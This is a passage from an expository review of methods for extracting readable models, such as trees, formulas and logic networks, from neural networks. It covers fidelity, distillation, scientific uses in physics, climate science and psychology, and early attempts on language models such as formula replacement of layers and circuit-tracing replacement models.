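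The network's mistakes are a better test, because an independent model is less likely to reproduce them. On a dataset about whether cars are acceptable to buyers, the simplified TREPAN tree agreed with the network on 95.1 percent of all test cases but on only 38.5 percent of those the network got wrong. The network seems to have got only 13 cases wrong, so the second figure is rough. The tree usually did not make the same mistake as the network, so it is a poor guide to why the network made it.

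High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that the extracted model keeps what made the network worth training. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear model to its predictions. The linear model matched the network with an R² of 0.92. These are the scores on the true costs:

| Model | R² on true costs |
|---|---|
| Network | 0.87 |
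| Linear model fitted directly to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear model fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The network outperformed the direct linear model by only 0.09, and all of that advantage could come from the 8 percent of the network's variation that the extracted model missed.

It is harder to explain why the extracted model did so much worse than the direct one. The best linear copy of a network differs from the best linear fit to the data only by the part of the network's error that is linear in the inputs. With these scores, that part would make up about 85 percent of the network's squared error, and a linear correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. Such a large improvement seems implausible, so some of the gap may come from the way Eshbaugh fitted the models or from chance differences between the training and test data.

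A second experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network only on the middle 80 percent of incomes and compared it with its linear copy inside and outside that range. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle range and in the top tenth of incomes. However, the copy was less accurate than the network in the middle range (typical error 0.72 versus 0.52) and more accurate in the top tenth (0.84 versus 0.93).

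### Smoothing the network first

Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026), in *Teaching the Teacher*, blame poor extracted formulas partly on the networks. They argue that ordinary training produces accurate but irregular functions, which short formulas cannot follow. Their remedy is to add a penalty for steepness during training:

loss = squared error + λ · average squared slope

The slope is the rate at which the output changes with each input. A ripple such as 0.01 sin(1000x) never changes the output by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. The penalty therefore discourages ripples that hardly affect accuracy but make the function hard to copy.

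Smoothing makes the network less accurate. For California house prices, the weakest penalty in the researchers' main table cut the average slope from 35 to 0.7 and the network's R² from 0.77 to 0.63. For concrete strength, R² fell from 0.84 to 0.73. Both smoothed networks were still much more accurate than formulas the researchers fitted directly to the data, whose R² was 0.43 for house prices and 0.10 for concrete.

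Dhar and colleagues then extracted formulas from ordinary and smoothed networks. Smoothing raised the formulas' R² against the true answers on all 20 datasets, by 0.053 on average. Three datasets account for more than half of the total gain, and the median gain was about 0.03. Part of the improvement could come from tuning, because the researchers chose among eight penalty strengths by performance on the training data, while the ordinary network had no such setting to adjust.

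Even after smoothing, 12 of the 20 formulas were still poor, with an R² below 0.4. Dhar and colleagues do not report the size of the formulas. They also do not report the accuracy of the networks on these 20 datasets, so the accuracy lost in extraction is unknown. The search seems to have caused much of the problem. It ran for only ten generations and could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One dataset, Friedman #1, is artificial and comes from a known formula with four terms, but the extracted formulas reached an R² of only 0.59 on it.

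Smoothing suits someone who wants an accurate formula and can train a new network. It does not help explain a network already in use, because the formula describes the smoothed network instead. Schaaf and colleagues had used a similar idea for trees in 2019, training networks with a different penalty that made the extracted trees smaller.

### Distillation into logic networks

A logic network is another kind of readable model. Its first layer turns each number into a yes-or-no condition, such as whether an enzyme level is above 40.6. Later layers combine the conditions two at a time with operations such as AND and OR, and the last layer counts the votes for each possible answer. Training is difficult because the choice between operations is all-or-nothing. The network is therefore usually trained with smooth mixtures of the operations, and each mixture is replaced by a single operation at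 the end.

Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, used an ordinary network to guide this training. They trained the logic network to minimise a weighted sum of two errors, one against the ordinary network's probabilities and one against the true answers. The probabilities carry more information than a yes or no because they also show how close each case was. They tried four versions of the method on 20 datasets. The table shows six of the datasets, with the most accurate version for each. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for each possible answer, and size is the number of operations needed for one prediction.

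| Dataset | Network accuracy | Logic network without distillation | Best distilled logic network | Size of network | Size of distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 79.3% | 59.4% | 74.9% | 13,600 | 66 |
| Heart disease | 83.8% | 79.7% | 86.6% | 13,200 | 210 |
| Repeat offending | 68.9% | 66.3% | 68.4% | 12,000 | 71 |
| Letter recognition | 97.0% | 72.6% | 75.5% | 20,100 | 252 |
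| Pancreatic cancer | 83.7% | 56.4% | 56.8% | 24,700 | 1,818 |
| Stroke | 94.9% | 77.3% | 75.4% | 11,800 | 41 |

The largest gain was more than 15 points, on liver disease, but picking the best of four versions by test accuracy overstates the benefit of distillation. Averaged over all 20 datasets, the networks scored 85.5 percent, the logic networks without distillation 76.9 percent, and the four distilled versions between 76.4 and 77.9 percent. Choosing one version in advance would therefore have gained at most one point on average and still left accuracy about eight points below the network's.

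Suh and Jha do not report how often the distilled models agree with the networks. Their results support distillation as a way to train a readable predictor, but don't show that the predictor describes the network. The heart-disease model is more accurate than its network, so the two must disagree on some cases.

Their example of a readable prediction is for a patient with hepatitis C. The model uses only four of the 12 inputs, and it counted eight votes for disease and seven for health. Some of the votes for disease came from conditions that the liver enzymes AST and GGT be *below* certain levels, although liver disease usually raises both. A doctor could notice this and question the model, which would be much harder with an ordinary network.

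### Formulas for one neighbourhood at a time

Even if no short formula fits the whole network, one may fit near a single input. LIME fits a linear model there. SLIME, which Fong and Motani proposed in 2025, instead fits a formula by symbolic regression, using random points around the input and the nearest real examples from the data.

Tan and colleagues compared SLIME with LIME on eight datasets, using five inputs from each. On the two datasets with numerical answers, house prices and concrete strength, SLIME was closer to the network at all ten inputs. Its median R² was 0.21, compared with about −27 for LIME. A negative R² means the model did worse than always predicting the average answer.

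These scores are weaker evidence about the value of formulas than they seem. A constant is a linear model, so a linear model fitted to the right neighbourhood should score close to zero or better. LIME's scores are so low that it must have been fitted to different inputs from the ones used to test it. Tan and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings, which probably covered a much wider region. A fairer comparison would fit a linear model and a formula to the same points.

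SLIME's fit was often poor. Its R² was above 0.6 at three of the ten inputs and below zero at four. For one house-price input, it returned −0.36x₂ + 1.43x₀/x₅, which is easy to read but has an R² of −0.17. The formulas for predicting income from census data used seven to ten of the 108 input variables. Tan and colleagues measured only agreement with the network, so we don't know how accurately these local formulas predict the true answers.

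### When a network cannot copy a network

A small tree cannot express everything a network can, but fidelity can be low even without this limitation. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained one network to copy another of exactly the same design. The first network sorted small photographs into 100 categories and was right on 70.5 percent of test images. The copy agreed with it on only 77 percent.

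Training did not produce a perfect copy, although one was possible because the second network could have had the same weights as the first. Even on the training images, agreement was only 79 percent after the usual 300 passes through the data and 83 percent after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the copy from a mixture of the first network's final weights and random ones. When the final weights made up 25 percent or less of the mixture, the copy ended up far from the original, but at 37.5 percent, agreement rose to nearly 100 percent. They conclude that training from a random start gets stuck in a different region of possible weights.

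In one experiment with a larger network, adding 50,000 artificial images made the copy agree with the original more often on test images, but agreement stayed below 80 percent. The copy had started out more accurate than the original, so it became less accurate as agreement rose. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, enough extra images raised agreement above 99 percent.

These experiments used images and some text, and the copies were no more readable than the originals. Trees and formulas are also found with different search methods. But the same problem could affect logic networks, which train in a similar way.

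### The case for skipping the network

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as bail and medical treatment, where a mistake can ruin someone's life, people should usually train a readable model directly on the data. Rudin points out that nobody would need the original model if an extracted one agreed with it on every input. An extracted model that agrees on 90 percent of inputs is wrong about the original on the rest, and users cannot tell which inputs those are.

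An extracted model may also use different inputs from the original. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS may depend on them in a non-linear way. A linear model could then use race to correct for its errors in modelling age. Good agreement between the two models' scores would not reveal this failure of internal fidelity.

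Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of data whose columns have a clear meaning. On such data, many quite different models often predict about equally well, which makes it more likely that one of them is simple. Rudin reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. With that many factors, even a 1 percent error rate in entering each one leaves at least one error in about 73 percent of forms.

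Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Much larger improvements came from reading the models, noticing problems in the data and fixing them. Formulas can also predict well without being extracted from a network. *Learning concise representations for regression by evolving networks of trees* (2018) used a method called FEAT to search for short formulas directly. Across a collection of datasets, FEAT predicted significantly better than neural networks and about as well as XGBoost, a leading method that adds up many decision trees.

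The evidence from the logic networks is mixed. The one without distillation scored within three points of the neural network on repeat offending, but more than 24 points below it on letter recognition and pancreatic cancer. Another kind of readable model might have done better, but these results show that choosing a readable model can greatly reduce performance.

### Where extraction has done better

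TREPAN's trees beat direct trees on all four of its datasets. In Lal and Mithal's experiments, the simplified version beat a direct tree by 4.1 points on predicting contraceptive use and 2.6 points on cars, but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. The clearest case for formulas is *FEAT-KD*, a 2025 method that first trains TabNet, a network that selects a few inputs at each internal step. It then finds a short formula for each step and combines the formulas in a weighted sum. The resulting formulas were more accurate and more compact than FEAT's.

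Training a tree on a network's answers can work better than training it directly on the data, plausibly for two reasons. First, the network can label extra examples, which matter most deep in the tree. Second, the network's answers can be less noisy than the data. Suppose ten similar patients each have a 70 percent risk of a disease, but by chance only five fall ill. A tree trained directly on these outcomes would underestimate the risk. A network that has learned from many other patients may give all ten a risk close to 70 percent, which is a better target for the tree. Smoothing could help in a similar way, by removing irregularities caused by noise in the training data.

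Neither reason applies to every simple model. An ordinary linear fit finds the best linear model for its training data, so a linear copy of a network cannot fit that data better. The copy will do better on new data only if the network has filtered out some noise. Extraction can help more when a simple model is hard to find directly or data is scarce, as is the case for trees and formulas.

Better methods for learning readable models directly from data could remove some of extraction's advantage. C4.5, the algorithm that TREPAN beat, dates from 1993 and chooses one test at a time without reconsidering earlier choices. Rudin's three rules came from CORELS, a newer algorithm that can prove that no other rule list scores better on the training data by the algorithm's own measure. Rudin's objection to comparing old readable methods with new networks also applies to comparing those methods with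 extraction.

The case for direct training also holds only if the goal is a good predictor. If a bank already uses a network to decide on loans, a separate model trained on the same data may be just as accurate but reject different people. An applicant who wants to know why the network turned them down needs a model with high fidelity to that network, including on cases the network gets wrong.

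## Case reports from science, where no law was known beforehand

When scientists extract a formula for something that has no known law, they have no right answer to compare it with, so they judge it by how well it predicts new data, whether it agrees with established theory, and whether it is useful. A formula can accurately predict new data from the simulation that supplied the training data and still fail elsewhere. Agreement with theory is reassuring, but a formula that agreed with it completely would contain nothing new.

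Some researchers say they "distilled" a formula from a network when they actually fitted it to the data and used the network only to choose the inputs. Such a formula doesn't describe the network, though it may describe the world well.

### Matter around dark matter halos

Dark matter gathers in clumps called halos. Cranmer and colleagues wanted to predict how much denser than average the matter around a halo is, using the masses, positions and velocities of the halo and its neighbours. Their data came from one moment in a simulated universe with 215,854 halos. For comparison, they used a hand-made formula that adds up the masses of all the neighbours within 20 distance units, or about 60 million light years:

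excess density = C₁ + (C₂ + C₃M) · (sum of the masses within 20 units)

M is the halo's own mass, and the Cs are constants fitted to the data.

They then trained a graph network that linked all halos within 50 units of each other, with a penalty on the size of the messages. Only one message component turned out to be informative, so the search had to explain just one number for each pair of halos. Combining the formulas for the network's parts gave

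excess density = C₁ + e / (C₂ + C₃M)

e = sum over the neighbours of (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rⱼ)^C₇)

where Mⱼ is a neighbour's mass and rⱼ its distance. The researchers refitted the constants to the original data, so the form of this equation came from the network and its constants from the simulation.

| Formula | Average error |
|---|---|
| The same value for every halo | 0.421 |
| Hand-made formula | 0.121 |
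| Extracted formula with velocities instead of masses | 0.120 |
| Extracted formula with masses | 0.088 |

The version without masses could be useful because astronomers can observe velocities more directly.

The best extracted formula's error is 27 percent lower than the hand-made formula's, but the hand-made formula was a weak baseline. It has three fitted constants instead of seven, and it excludes everything beyond 20 units, whereas in the extracted formula a neighbour's influence fades gradually with distance. Giving closer masses more weight is a natural way to predict how much matter is nearby, and an astronomer who had tried this by hand might have achieved part of the improvement.

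In a second experiment, Cranmer and colleagues compared the formula with the network it came from. They withheld the 20 percent of halos in the densest surroundings and trained a new network on the rest. The formula they extracted from it had the same form as before.

| | Average error on the training halos | Average error on the hidden halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

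Replacing the network with the formula raised the error by 28 percent on familiar halos but lowered it by 37 percent on the hidden ones. The result on the hidden halos is better evidence for the formula than the comparison with the hand-made one, because these halos were unlike any in the training data, although they came from the same simulated universe. Cranmer and colleagues left a detailed interpretation of the formula to a later study. In 2026, Tan and colleagues still described the formula as a discovery because it outperformed hand-made ones.

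### Forces in a dusty plasma

A dusty plasma is an electrically charged gas with small particles floating in it. Physicists at Emory University filmed plastic spheres about a hundredth of a millimetre wide in such a gas and used neural networks to work out the forces between them. *Learning force laws in many-body systems* (Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2023) describes the work, which PNAS published in 2025 under a different title.

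Charged gas streams past each sphere and leaves a wake below it. The wake affects other spheres, so the forces between two spheres at different heights don't have to be equal and opposite. The upper sphere can attract the lower one while the lower one repels the upper one.

Yu and colleagues assumed that a sphere's horizontal acceleration has three parts:

acceleration = effect of the other spheres + effect of the surroundings − drag · velocity

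They trained three small networks together, one for each part, on recordings of 9 to 18 spheres. One recording was only 49 seconds long. The networks' combined predictions had an R² above 0.99 on test data in all five experiments.

That figure applies only to the total acceleration. One network's errors could cancel another's, so a high R² doesn't show that each part is right. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated each sphere's mass in two ways. First, they used the drag network and a known law of friction in gases to calculate the sphere's diameter, and so its mass. They then made a second estimate from the interaction network, using the fact that two spheres at the same height exert equal and opposite forces on each other, so the lighter one accelerates more. The two estimates agreed well. This is strong evidence that the separate parts are correct, because nothing in training required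 the estimates to match.

The formula itself did not come from a symbolic search. The researchers took a standard approximation for the force between two charged particles in a plasma and fitted it to the interaction network's output for spheres at the same height:

force = (A/ρ) · (1/ρ + 1/λ) · e^(−ρ/λ)

Here ρ is the horizontal distance, A depends on the two charges, and λ is the screening length, which determines how quickly the force fades. The fitted curve differs systematically from the network's output, so it loses some of what the network learned. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the wakes, which the formula leaves out.

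The discoveries came from the fitted numbers. According to the usual theory, a sphere's charge is proportional to its radius, and therefore to the 1/3 power of its mass. Yu and colleagues found powers between 0.30 and 0.80 in the five experiments, with higher powers at higher gas pressure. Doubling a sphere's mass would increase its charge by 26 percent under the usual theory, but by 74 percent with a power of 0.80. They also found a longer screening length for larger spheres, although theorists usually assume it depends only on the plasma.

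To check that their method had not created these effects, Yu and colleagues simulated particles that obeyed the usual theory and analysed them in the same way. The method recovered the masses and charges correctly. The screening length came out 35 percent too short when they included wakes, so they warn readers to interpret it with care.

The result for the charges seems fairly solid, but the trend with pressure rests on five experiments at three pressures. The team's earlier conference abstract, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, had announced a single power of 0.74 as a new scaling law, but with more experiments that number became a range. Yu and colleagues cannot yet explain the range. Collisions in the gas are the obvious candidate, but they should push the power below 1/3.

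### A formula for cloud cover

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells that are often 50 to 100 km wide. A cell this large is rarely all clear or all cloudy, so the model needs a formula for the share of it that clouds cover. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) looked for a better one. They used a much more detailed simulation, with cells about 2.5 km wide, and averaged its output over cells of about 80 km:

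1. They trained networks on a growing number of inputs, each time adding the one of 24 candidates that improved the predictions most. The first five were relative humidity, cloud ice, cloud water, temperature and the rate at which humidity changes with height.
2. They ran PySR and a second symbolic regression program on the simulation data, using these five inputs.
3. The searches produced about 600 formulas. The researchers kept those that were readable, had an R² above 0.9 and met most of seven physical conditions. One condition was that more humidity should never mean less cloud.
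4. They refitted the constants of the chosen formulas.

The networks therefore determined which inputs to use, but the formula came from the simulation data. A method that examines how a network's output changes with each input had worked poorly on this data.

The table compares the chosen formula with other models. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points of cloud cover.

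| Model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Best linear model | 15.8 |
| Best polynomial | 13.8 |
| Chosen formula, with five inputs | 10.2 |
| Network with ten inputs | 5.9 |
| Network with all 24 inputs | 5.5 |

Linear models in turn did better than the existing scheme in the climate model that Grundner and colleagues wanted to improve. Grundner and colleagues call the formula's performance comparable to that of neural networks, but its mean squared error is 3.4 times that of the best network. A network with just four inputs also predicted slightly better than the formula, so the formula's larger error is not due only to its missing inputs.

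The formula has 11 adjustable constants and adds up three terms. The first depends on humidity and temperature, the second on how humidity changes with height, and the third is

−1 / (water/1.16 + ice/0.31 + 1.06)

with cloud water and ice in milligrams per kilogram of air. The result is limited to between 0 and 100 percent, and to zero if there is no water or ice. At average temperature and 60 percent humidity, the first term is 0.44. Suppose humidity doesn't change with height, and there are 10 mg of water and no ice. The second term is then zero and the third is −0.10, so clouds cover 34 percent of the cell. Raising the humidity to 80 percent increases the first term to 0.75 and the cloud cover to 65 percent. The third term also shows that a milligram of ice has nearly four times as much effect as a milligram of water.

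Being able to read the formula helped Grundner and colleagues correct it. In dry air at average temperatures, it wrongly predicted more cloud as humidity fell. They calculated the humidity at which this began and made the formula ignore any further drop, a change that affected about 1 percent of cases. The 24-input network made a similar mistake above 95 percent humidity, and they saw no easy way to correct it.

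### Later tests of the cloud formula

Grundner and colleagues next tried the models on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. None worked well at first, with R² below 0.15. The researchers then refitted each model to a single column of air at a single moment. The formula's mean squared error fell to 148, compared with 200 for the networks with five or six inputs. With a year of data from that column, these networks overtook the formula. A short formula can adapt to new conditions from few examples because it has few constants to adjust, but this advantage disappears once there is enough data.

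A harder test is to run the formula inside a climate model, where an error in cloud cover changes the radiation and can lead to further errors. In *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025) ran this test in ICON, a German climate model. With the original constants, the amounts of sunlight and heat passing through the top of the simulated atmosphere were far from the observed values, so they had to retune 24 constants, some in the formula and some elsewhere in the model.

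They then simulated the years 1979 to 1999 and compared the results with observations. The error in cloud cover was 15.4 percent lower than with the old scheme, and 75.8 percent lower over the Southern Ocean. They had retuned the model with the old scheme in the same way, so retuning alone doesn't explain the improvement. The simulation of reflected sunlight improved only slightly, and the simulated cloud cover over Canada and Greenland, which was already too high, increased further. In a simulation with the sea surface 4 °C warmer, the clouds changed in physically plausible ways.

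Of the three formulas from the physical sciences, this one has passed the most demanding test and relied least on a network. The 2025 paper describes it as the product of "symbolic distillation", but the researchers distilled a detailed simulation rather than a network. *Maximum updraft velocity beyond CAPE* (2026), on the speed of rising air in storms, uses "distillation" in much the same way. Its networks identify inputs that work across different kinds of storm, and the search then fits equations to the simulated storms.

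### Theories of choice

Psychologists have many simple theories of how people choose between gambles, and they can use a neural network to measure how much each theory misses. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices between thousands of pairs of gambles and trained several networks on them, each restricted to a different kind of theory. One network could only learn how much people value each amount of money. Another could also learn how people distort probabilities, for example by giving too much weight to small ones. In the least restricted network, a gamble's value could depend on the alternative.

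If a restriction makes the predictions much worse, people probably don't follow that kind of theory. The least restricted network predicted best, which suggests that people judge a gamble by comparison with the alternative. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that predicted almost as well. It switches between two ways of valuing money and two ways of weighting probabilities, depending on the pair of gambles. They fitted the details of this model to the data, using the networks to decide what form it should take and to measure how much accuracy was still missing.

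In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths turned this use of a network into a general method. They applied it to the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The method works like this:

1. Train a large network on people's decisions.
2. Fit a simple, readable model to the same decisions.
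3. Find the dilemmas where the simple model and the network disagree most.
4. Work out what these dilemmas have in common, add it to the simple model, and repeat.

The usual approach of looking for dilemmas where the simple model disagrees with the data works badly when only a few people have judged each dilemma. If 25 people judge a dilemma in which 60 percent of the public would spare the pedestrians, the share in the sample will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Among 10,000 such dilemmas, several hundred will have sample shares that are off by more than 20 points by chance, and these will hide any dilemma where the simple model is really wrong by 10 points. The network learns from all the dilemmas together, so its predictions contain much less of this noise.

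However, the network can also be wrong, and step 3 cannot distinguish its mistakes from the simple model's. Each new effect therefore needs its own test. Agrawal and colleagues independently validated three effects they had found this way. People wrote every term in the final model, so it is not a copy of the network, but the remaining gap between the two shows how much predictable behaviour the model still misses.

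### Recurrent networks with one to four units

Another approach is to train a network small enough to understand. Li, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to predict the next choice of an individual animal or person in simple learning tasks. In one task, a monkey repeatedly chose between two options, one rewarded 70 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. These probabilities swapped without warning. The network received the previous choice and its outcome, and carried only one to four numbers from one trial to the next.

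On the animal data, these networks predicted choices better than over 30 existing models, and larger networks did no better. Although they have little memory, the networks with one or two units have 40 to 80 weights, while the existing models have 2 to 10 adjustable constants.

If the network stores a single number, that number determines how strongly the animal prefers one option, and researchers can graph how each possible outcome changes the preference instead of reading the weights directly. Li and colleagues compared such graphs with those of existing models. In one model, the monkey knows that the two options swap, so it treats a failure of option A exactly like a success of option B. The monkey's network did not do this and looked more like a model in which the monkey simply keeps a running value for each option.

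In the standard version of that model, the value of the chosen option moves towards 1 after a reward and towards 0 after a failure. A network with two units showed a different pattern, in which the value of an option that fails moves towards the value of the other option. Suppose the values are 0.8 and 0.3, and each failure moves the value halfway. If the better option fails twice in a row, its value falls to 0.4 and then 0.2 in the standard model, so the monkey prefers the other option. In the new version, it falls to 0.55 and then 0.425. Further failures bring it closer to 0.3 but never below, so the monkey approaches indifference but never comes to prefer the other option.

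Li and colleagues added this rule to the standard model, which then predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the two-unit network. The extraction was successful because a one-sentence rule accounts for most of the network's advantage. They also trained networks on simulated animals whose strategies they knew. These networks predicted as well as the true models, and the best ones stored as many numbers as the true strategy.

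The approach needs a lot of data. The networks outperformed existing models only with 500 to 3,000 trials per animal, and experiments with people usually have fewer. Li and colleagues therefore trained a large network on all the subjects and used its predictions to train a small one for each individual. For one mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

For human data, the networks that predicted best had 5 to 20 units, too many to plot. Networks with two to four units still beat existing models that store as many numbers. To interpret the networks fitted to human data, Li and colleagues approximated the trial-to-trial changes in preferences with linear equations. They acknowledge that the gains in accuracy were sometimes modest and that the approach may not scale to more complex tasks.

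They also used their graphs to study a larger network that had learned to earn rewards in one of these tasks. The graphs showed that it worked much like the model in which a failure of one option counts as a success of the other. Earlier researchers had concluded from the network's choices that it planned ahead using a model of the task, but the two strategies can produce similar choices.

None of this shows that the animals' brains work like the networks. Researchers need recordings of brain activity for that. *Setting up for failure* (Radmard, Bays and Lengyel, 2025) trained recurrent networks to reproduce the characteristic mistakes of people and animals as well as their correct answers. The networks' internal activity had features that other researchers had already found in recordings from macaques.

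### Models of the retina and visual cortex

Deep networks predict the responses of many neurons in the visual system to images better than any other available model, but they can have millions of weights. In *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019), Tanaka and colleagues started with a three-layer network trained to predict the responses of a retina to natural scenes. They chose a few well-known effects, such as the burst of activity when a regular series of flashes stops. For each effect, they identified the network's internal channels that contributed most and kept only those. The resulting circuits are small enough to compare with what biologists know about retinal cells. Each circuit is meant to explain one effect, so it can't replace the network as a general predictor.

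In *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex* (2023), Cowley and colleagues trained a large group of networks to predict the responses of neurons in V4, a region in the middle of the visual system, and then trained much smaller networks to copy them. The small networks had about 5,000 times fewer weights and were about as accurate. The researchers also used the small networks to design new images and checked how real neurons responded to them. One small network was simple enough that they could work out how it detected dots.

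A smaller network can still be hard to understand. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) also trains a compact network on a larger one's predictions, but uses it as a substitute for the brain in simulated experiments. The compact network must predict accurately for this purpose, but researchers can use it without understanding how it works.

### What the successes have in common

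All of these successes involve only a few quantities. The dark matter formula came from a single message component, the interaction network in the plasma study had five inputs, and the cloud formula used five of 24 candidates. The decision rules came from networks that store one or two numbers.

This partly reflects the limits of the search. Grundner and colleagues found that PySR used only five or six inputs however many it received, and the other program used three or four. If a problem depends on dozens of inputs, such a search will still return a short formula, but it will be less accurate. *Autoencoders for Symbolic Distillation of Black-Boxes* (2026) reports this kind of loss in particle physics. The networks in that study classify sprays of particles from collisions, using data on every particle. To make a symbolic search possible, another network first compresses each spray into a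 short list of numbers. The resulting formulas tend to classify less well than the original networks.

Subject experts also made many of the important choices. The plasma networks could separate drag from the forces between spheres only because physicists had given each its own network. Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025) reports that finding the right structure took more than a year of weekly meetings. For the cloud formula, experts supplied the candidate inputs and the physical conditions.

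It is hard to tell from successes alone which of these features are necessary, since failed projects may have had them too. The best evidence that a narrow bottleneck is needed comes from the experiments with known forces, where unrestricted networks predicted just as well but their messages did not resemble forces. There is no similar comparison for the role of experts.

### Whether failures go unpublished

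Extraction often fails in tests where researchers already know the law. For example, Cranmer and colleagues' preferred version of the graph network did not recover the force between electric charges. If the force had been unknown, they could not have known that a simple formula existed, and they would probably have had little to publish. Nobody records all such attempts, so the published cases can't show how often extraction works.

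Even the successful projects show signs of selection. Grundner and colleagues chose one formula from about 600, partly because it had adapted best to the ERA5 data. Its good result on ERA5 is therefore not a fully independent test, whereas the later climate simulation is. They also say that many machine-learned components for climate models never get such a test, because putting one into a running model takes a lot of time and expert tuning. Published results can therefore make a component look successful even if it would fail inside a climate model.

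Repeating the search can at least show whether a formula is a fluke. *Discovering Equations for the Thermodynamics of South Asian Monsoon Precipitation* (2026) runs every search from three random starting points and, where possible, favours equations whose structure appears more than once. This guards against accidents of the search, but not against errors in the data or unpublished failures.

Ilya Nemenman, one of the plasma physicists, said in 2025 that there were "very few examples" of an AI system directly finding something fundamentally new. Unpublished failures may partly explain this, and so may a lack of attempts. Tan and colleagues still called symbolic distillation "underexplored" in 2026.

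## Attempts on large language models

Decompilation into RASP has worked on transformers that have at most four layers and were trained on a single task. Even a small language model often has more than twenty layers and handles many kinds of text. Researchers have therefore tried to simplify a model's answers to one kind of question, one of its layers, or the computation behind one predicted word, rather than the whole model.

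### Formulas for a model's arithmetic

Tan and colleagues gave four kinds of calculation to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion weights. It had to add two three-digit numbers, multiply two three-digit numbers, convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, and count the ones in a six-digit string of zeros and ones. They then ran PySR on the inputs and the model's answers. The correct formula was on the Pareto front for every task except counting, but PySR's selection rule preferred a different formula each time. For multiplication, it chose

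x₀x₁ + x₁ / (1.66 − 31.3 sin x₀)

For 484 × 726, the second term is about −165, so the formula gives 351,219 instead of 351,384. Tan and colleagues interpret such terms as systematic errors in the model's arithmetic.

The extra term could also be an artefact of the search. It is usually tiny compared with the product, but it becomes very large when 31.3 sin x₀ is close to 1.66. With the constants as printed, this happens at x₀ = 223, where the term is several times as large as the product. Such a term lets the search fit a few wildly wrong answers without changing the rest. Tan and colleagues list the formulas without saying how closely they match the model's answers, so readers cannot tell which explanation is right. Because the model often wrote out steps before answering, the formulas summarise the result of a whole written calculation rather than a single pass through the network.

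The formula chosen for counting uses only the first four of the six digits. Tan and colleagues suggest a link to proofs that transformers with limited numerical precision cannot count exactly when inputs can be arbitrarily long. Those proofs don't explain a failure on six digits, because there are only 64 possible strings and a network could memorise the answers.

### Formulas in place of a layer

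Tan and colleagues also put formulas inside a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Each of its 28 layers contains a feed-forward block, a small network that the model applies separately at every position in the text. The block takes in 1,536 numbers, expands them to 8,960 and returns 1,536. That is far too many variables for symbolic regression, so the researchers kept only the 32 directions in which the inputs vary most and the 8 in which the outputs vary most. They then used PySR to find a formula for each of the 8 output directions.

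They measured the damage by perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The original model's perplexity was 10.79. The table shows how much perplexity rose as they replaced more layers, starting with those that mattered least. In the "compression only" column, the original block still runs, but with compressed inputs and outputs.

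| Layers changed | Formulas | Compression only | Block removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.451 | 0.565 |
| 4 | 2.547 | 2.955 | 3.815 |
| 7 | 6.375 | 10.059 | 9.262 |
| 10 | 19.723 | 58.727 | 40.816 |

With one layer changed, the formulas cost no more than compression alone, so Tan and colleagues conclude that compression causes most of the loss.

The result is less impressive when compared with removing the least important block altogether, which raises perplexity by only 0.565 (last column). The formulas therefore recover about a fifth of what that block contributes. With four layers, they recover about a third. The method also fails completely on some layers. In the model's second layer, compression alone raised perplexity by 4.8, while compression with formulas raised it by 1,982.

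Replacing one layer with formulas makes the model 2.4 percent faster, and replacing four makes it 9.8 percent faster. But Llama-3.2-1B is 14 percent faster than the version with five replaced layers and has the same perplexity. The formulas are also hard to interpret, because each variable is a weighted sum of 1,536 activations with no obvious meaning.

### Replacement models

Single neurons are hard to interpret, and one suspected reason is superposition, meaning that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore looked for units that are easier to interpret.

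Ameisen and colleagues trained an additional network made of units called features. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of the model's internal state at one layer passes a threshold. It then contributes to an estimate of the output of the feed-forward block in that layer and in every later one. They trained the network to match the blocks' outputs, with a penalty for having many features active at once. They then replaced the blocks with the features, left the attention mechanism unchanged, and called the result a replacement model.

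Researchers built replacement models for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest replacements had 10 million features for the research model and 30 million for Haiku. They are simpler only in that few features are active at a time, on average 88 per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku.

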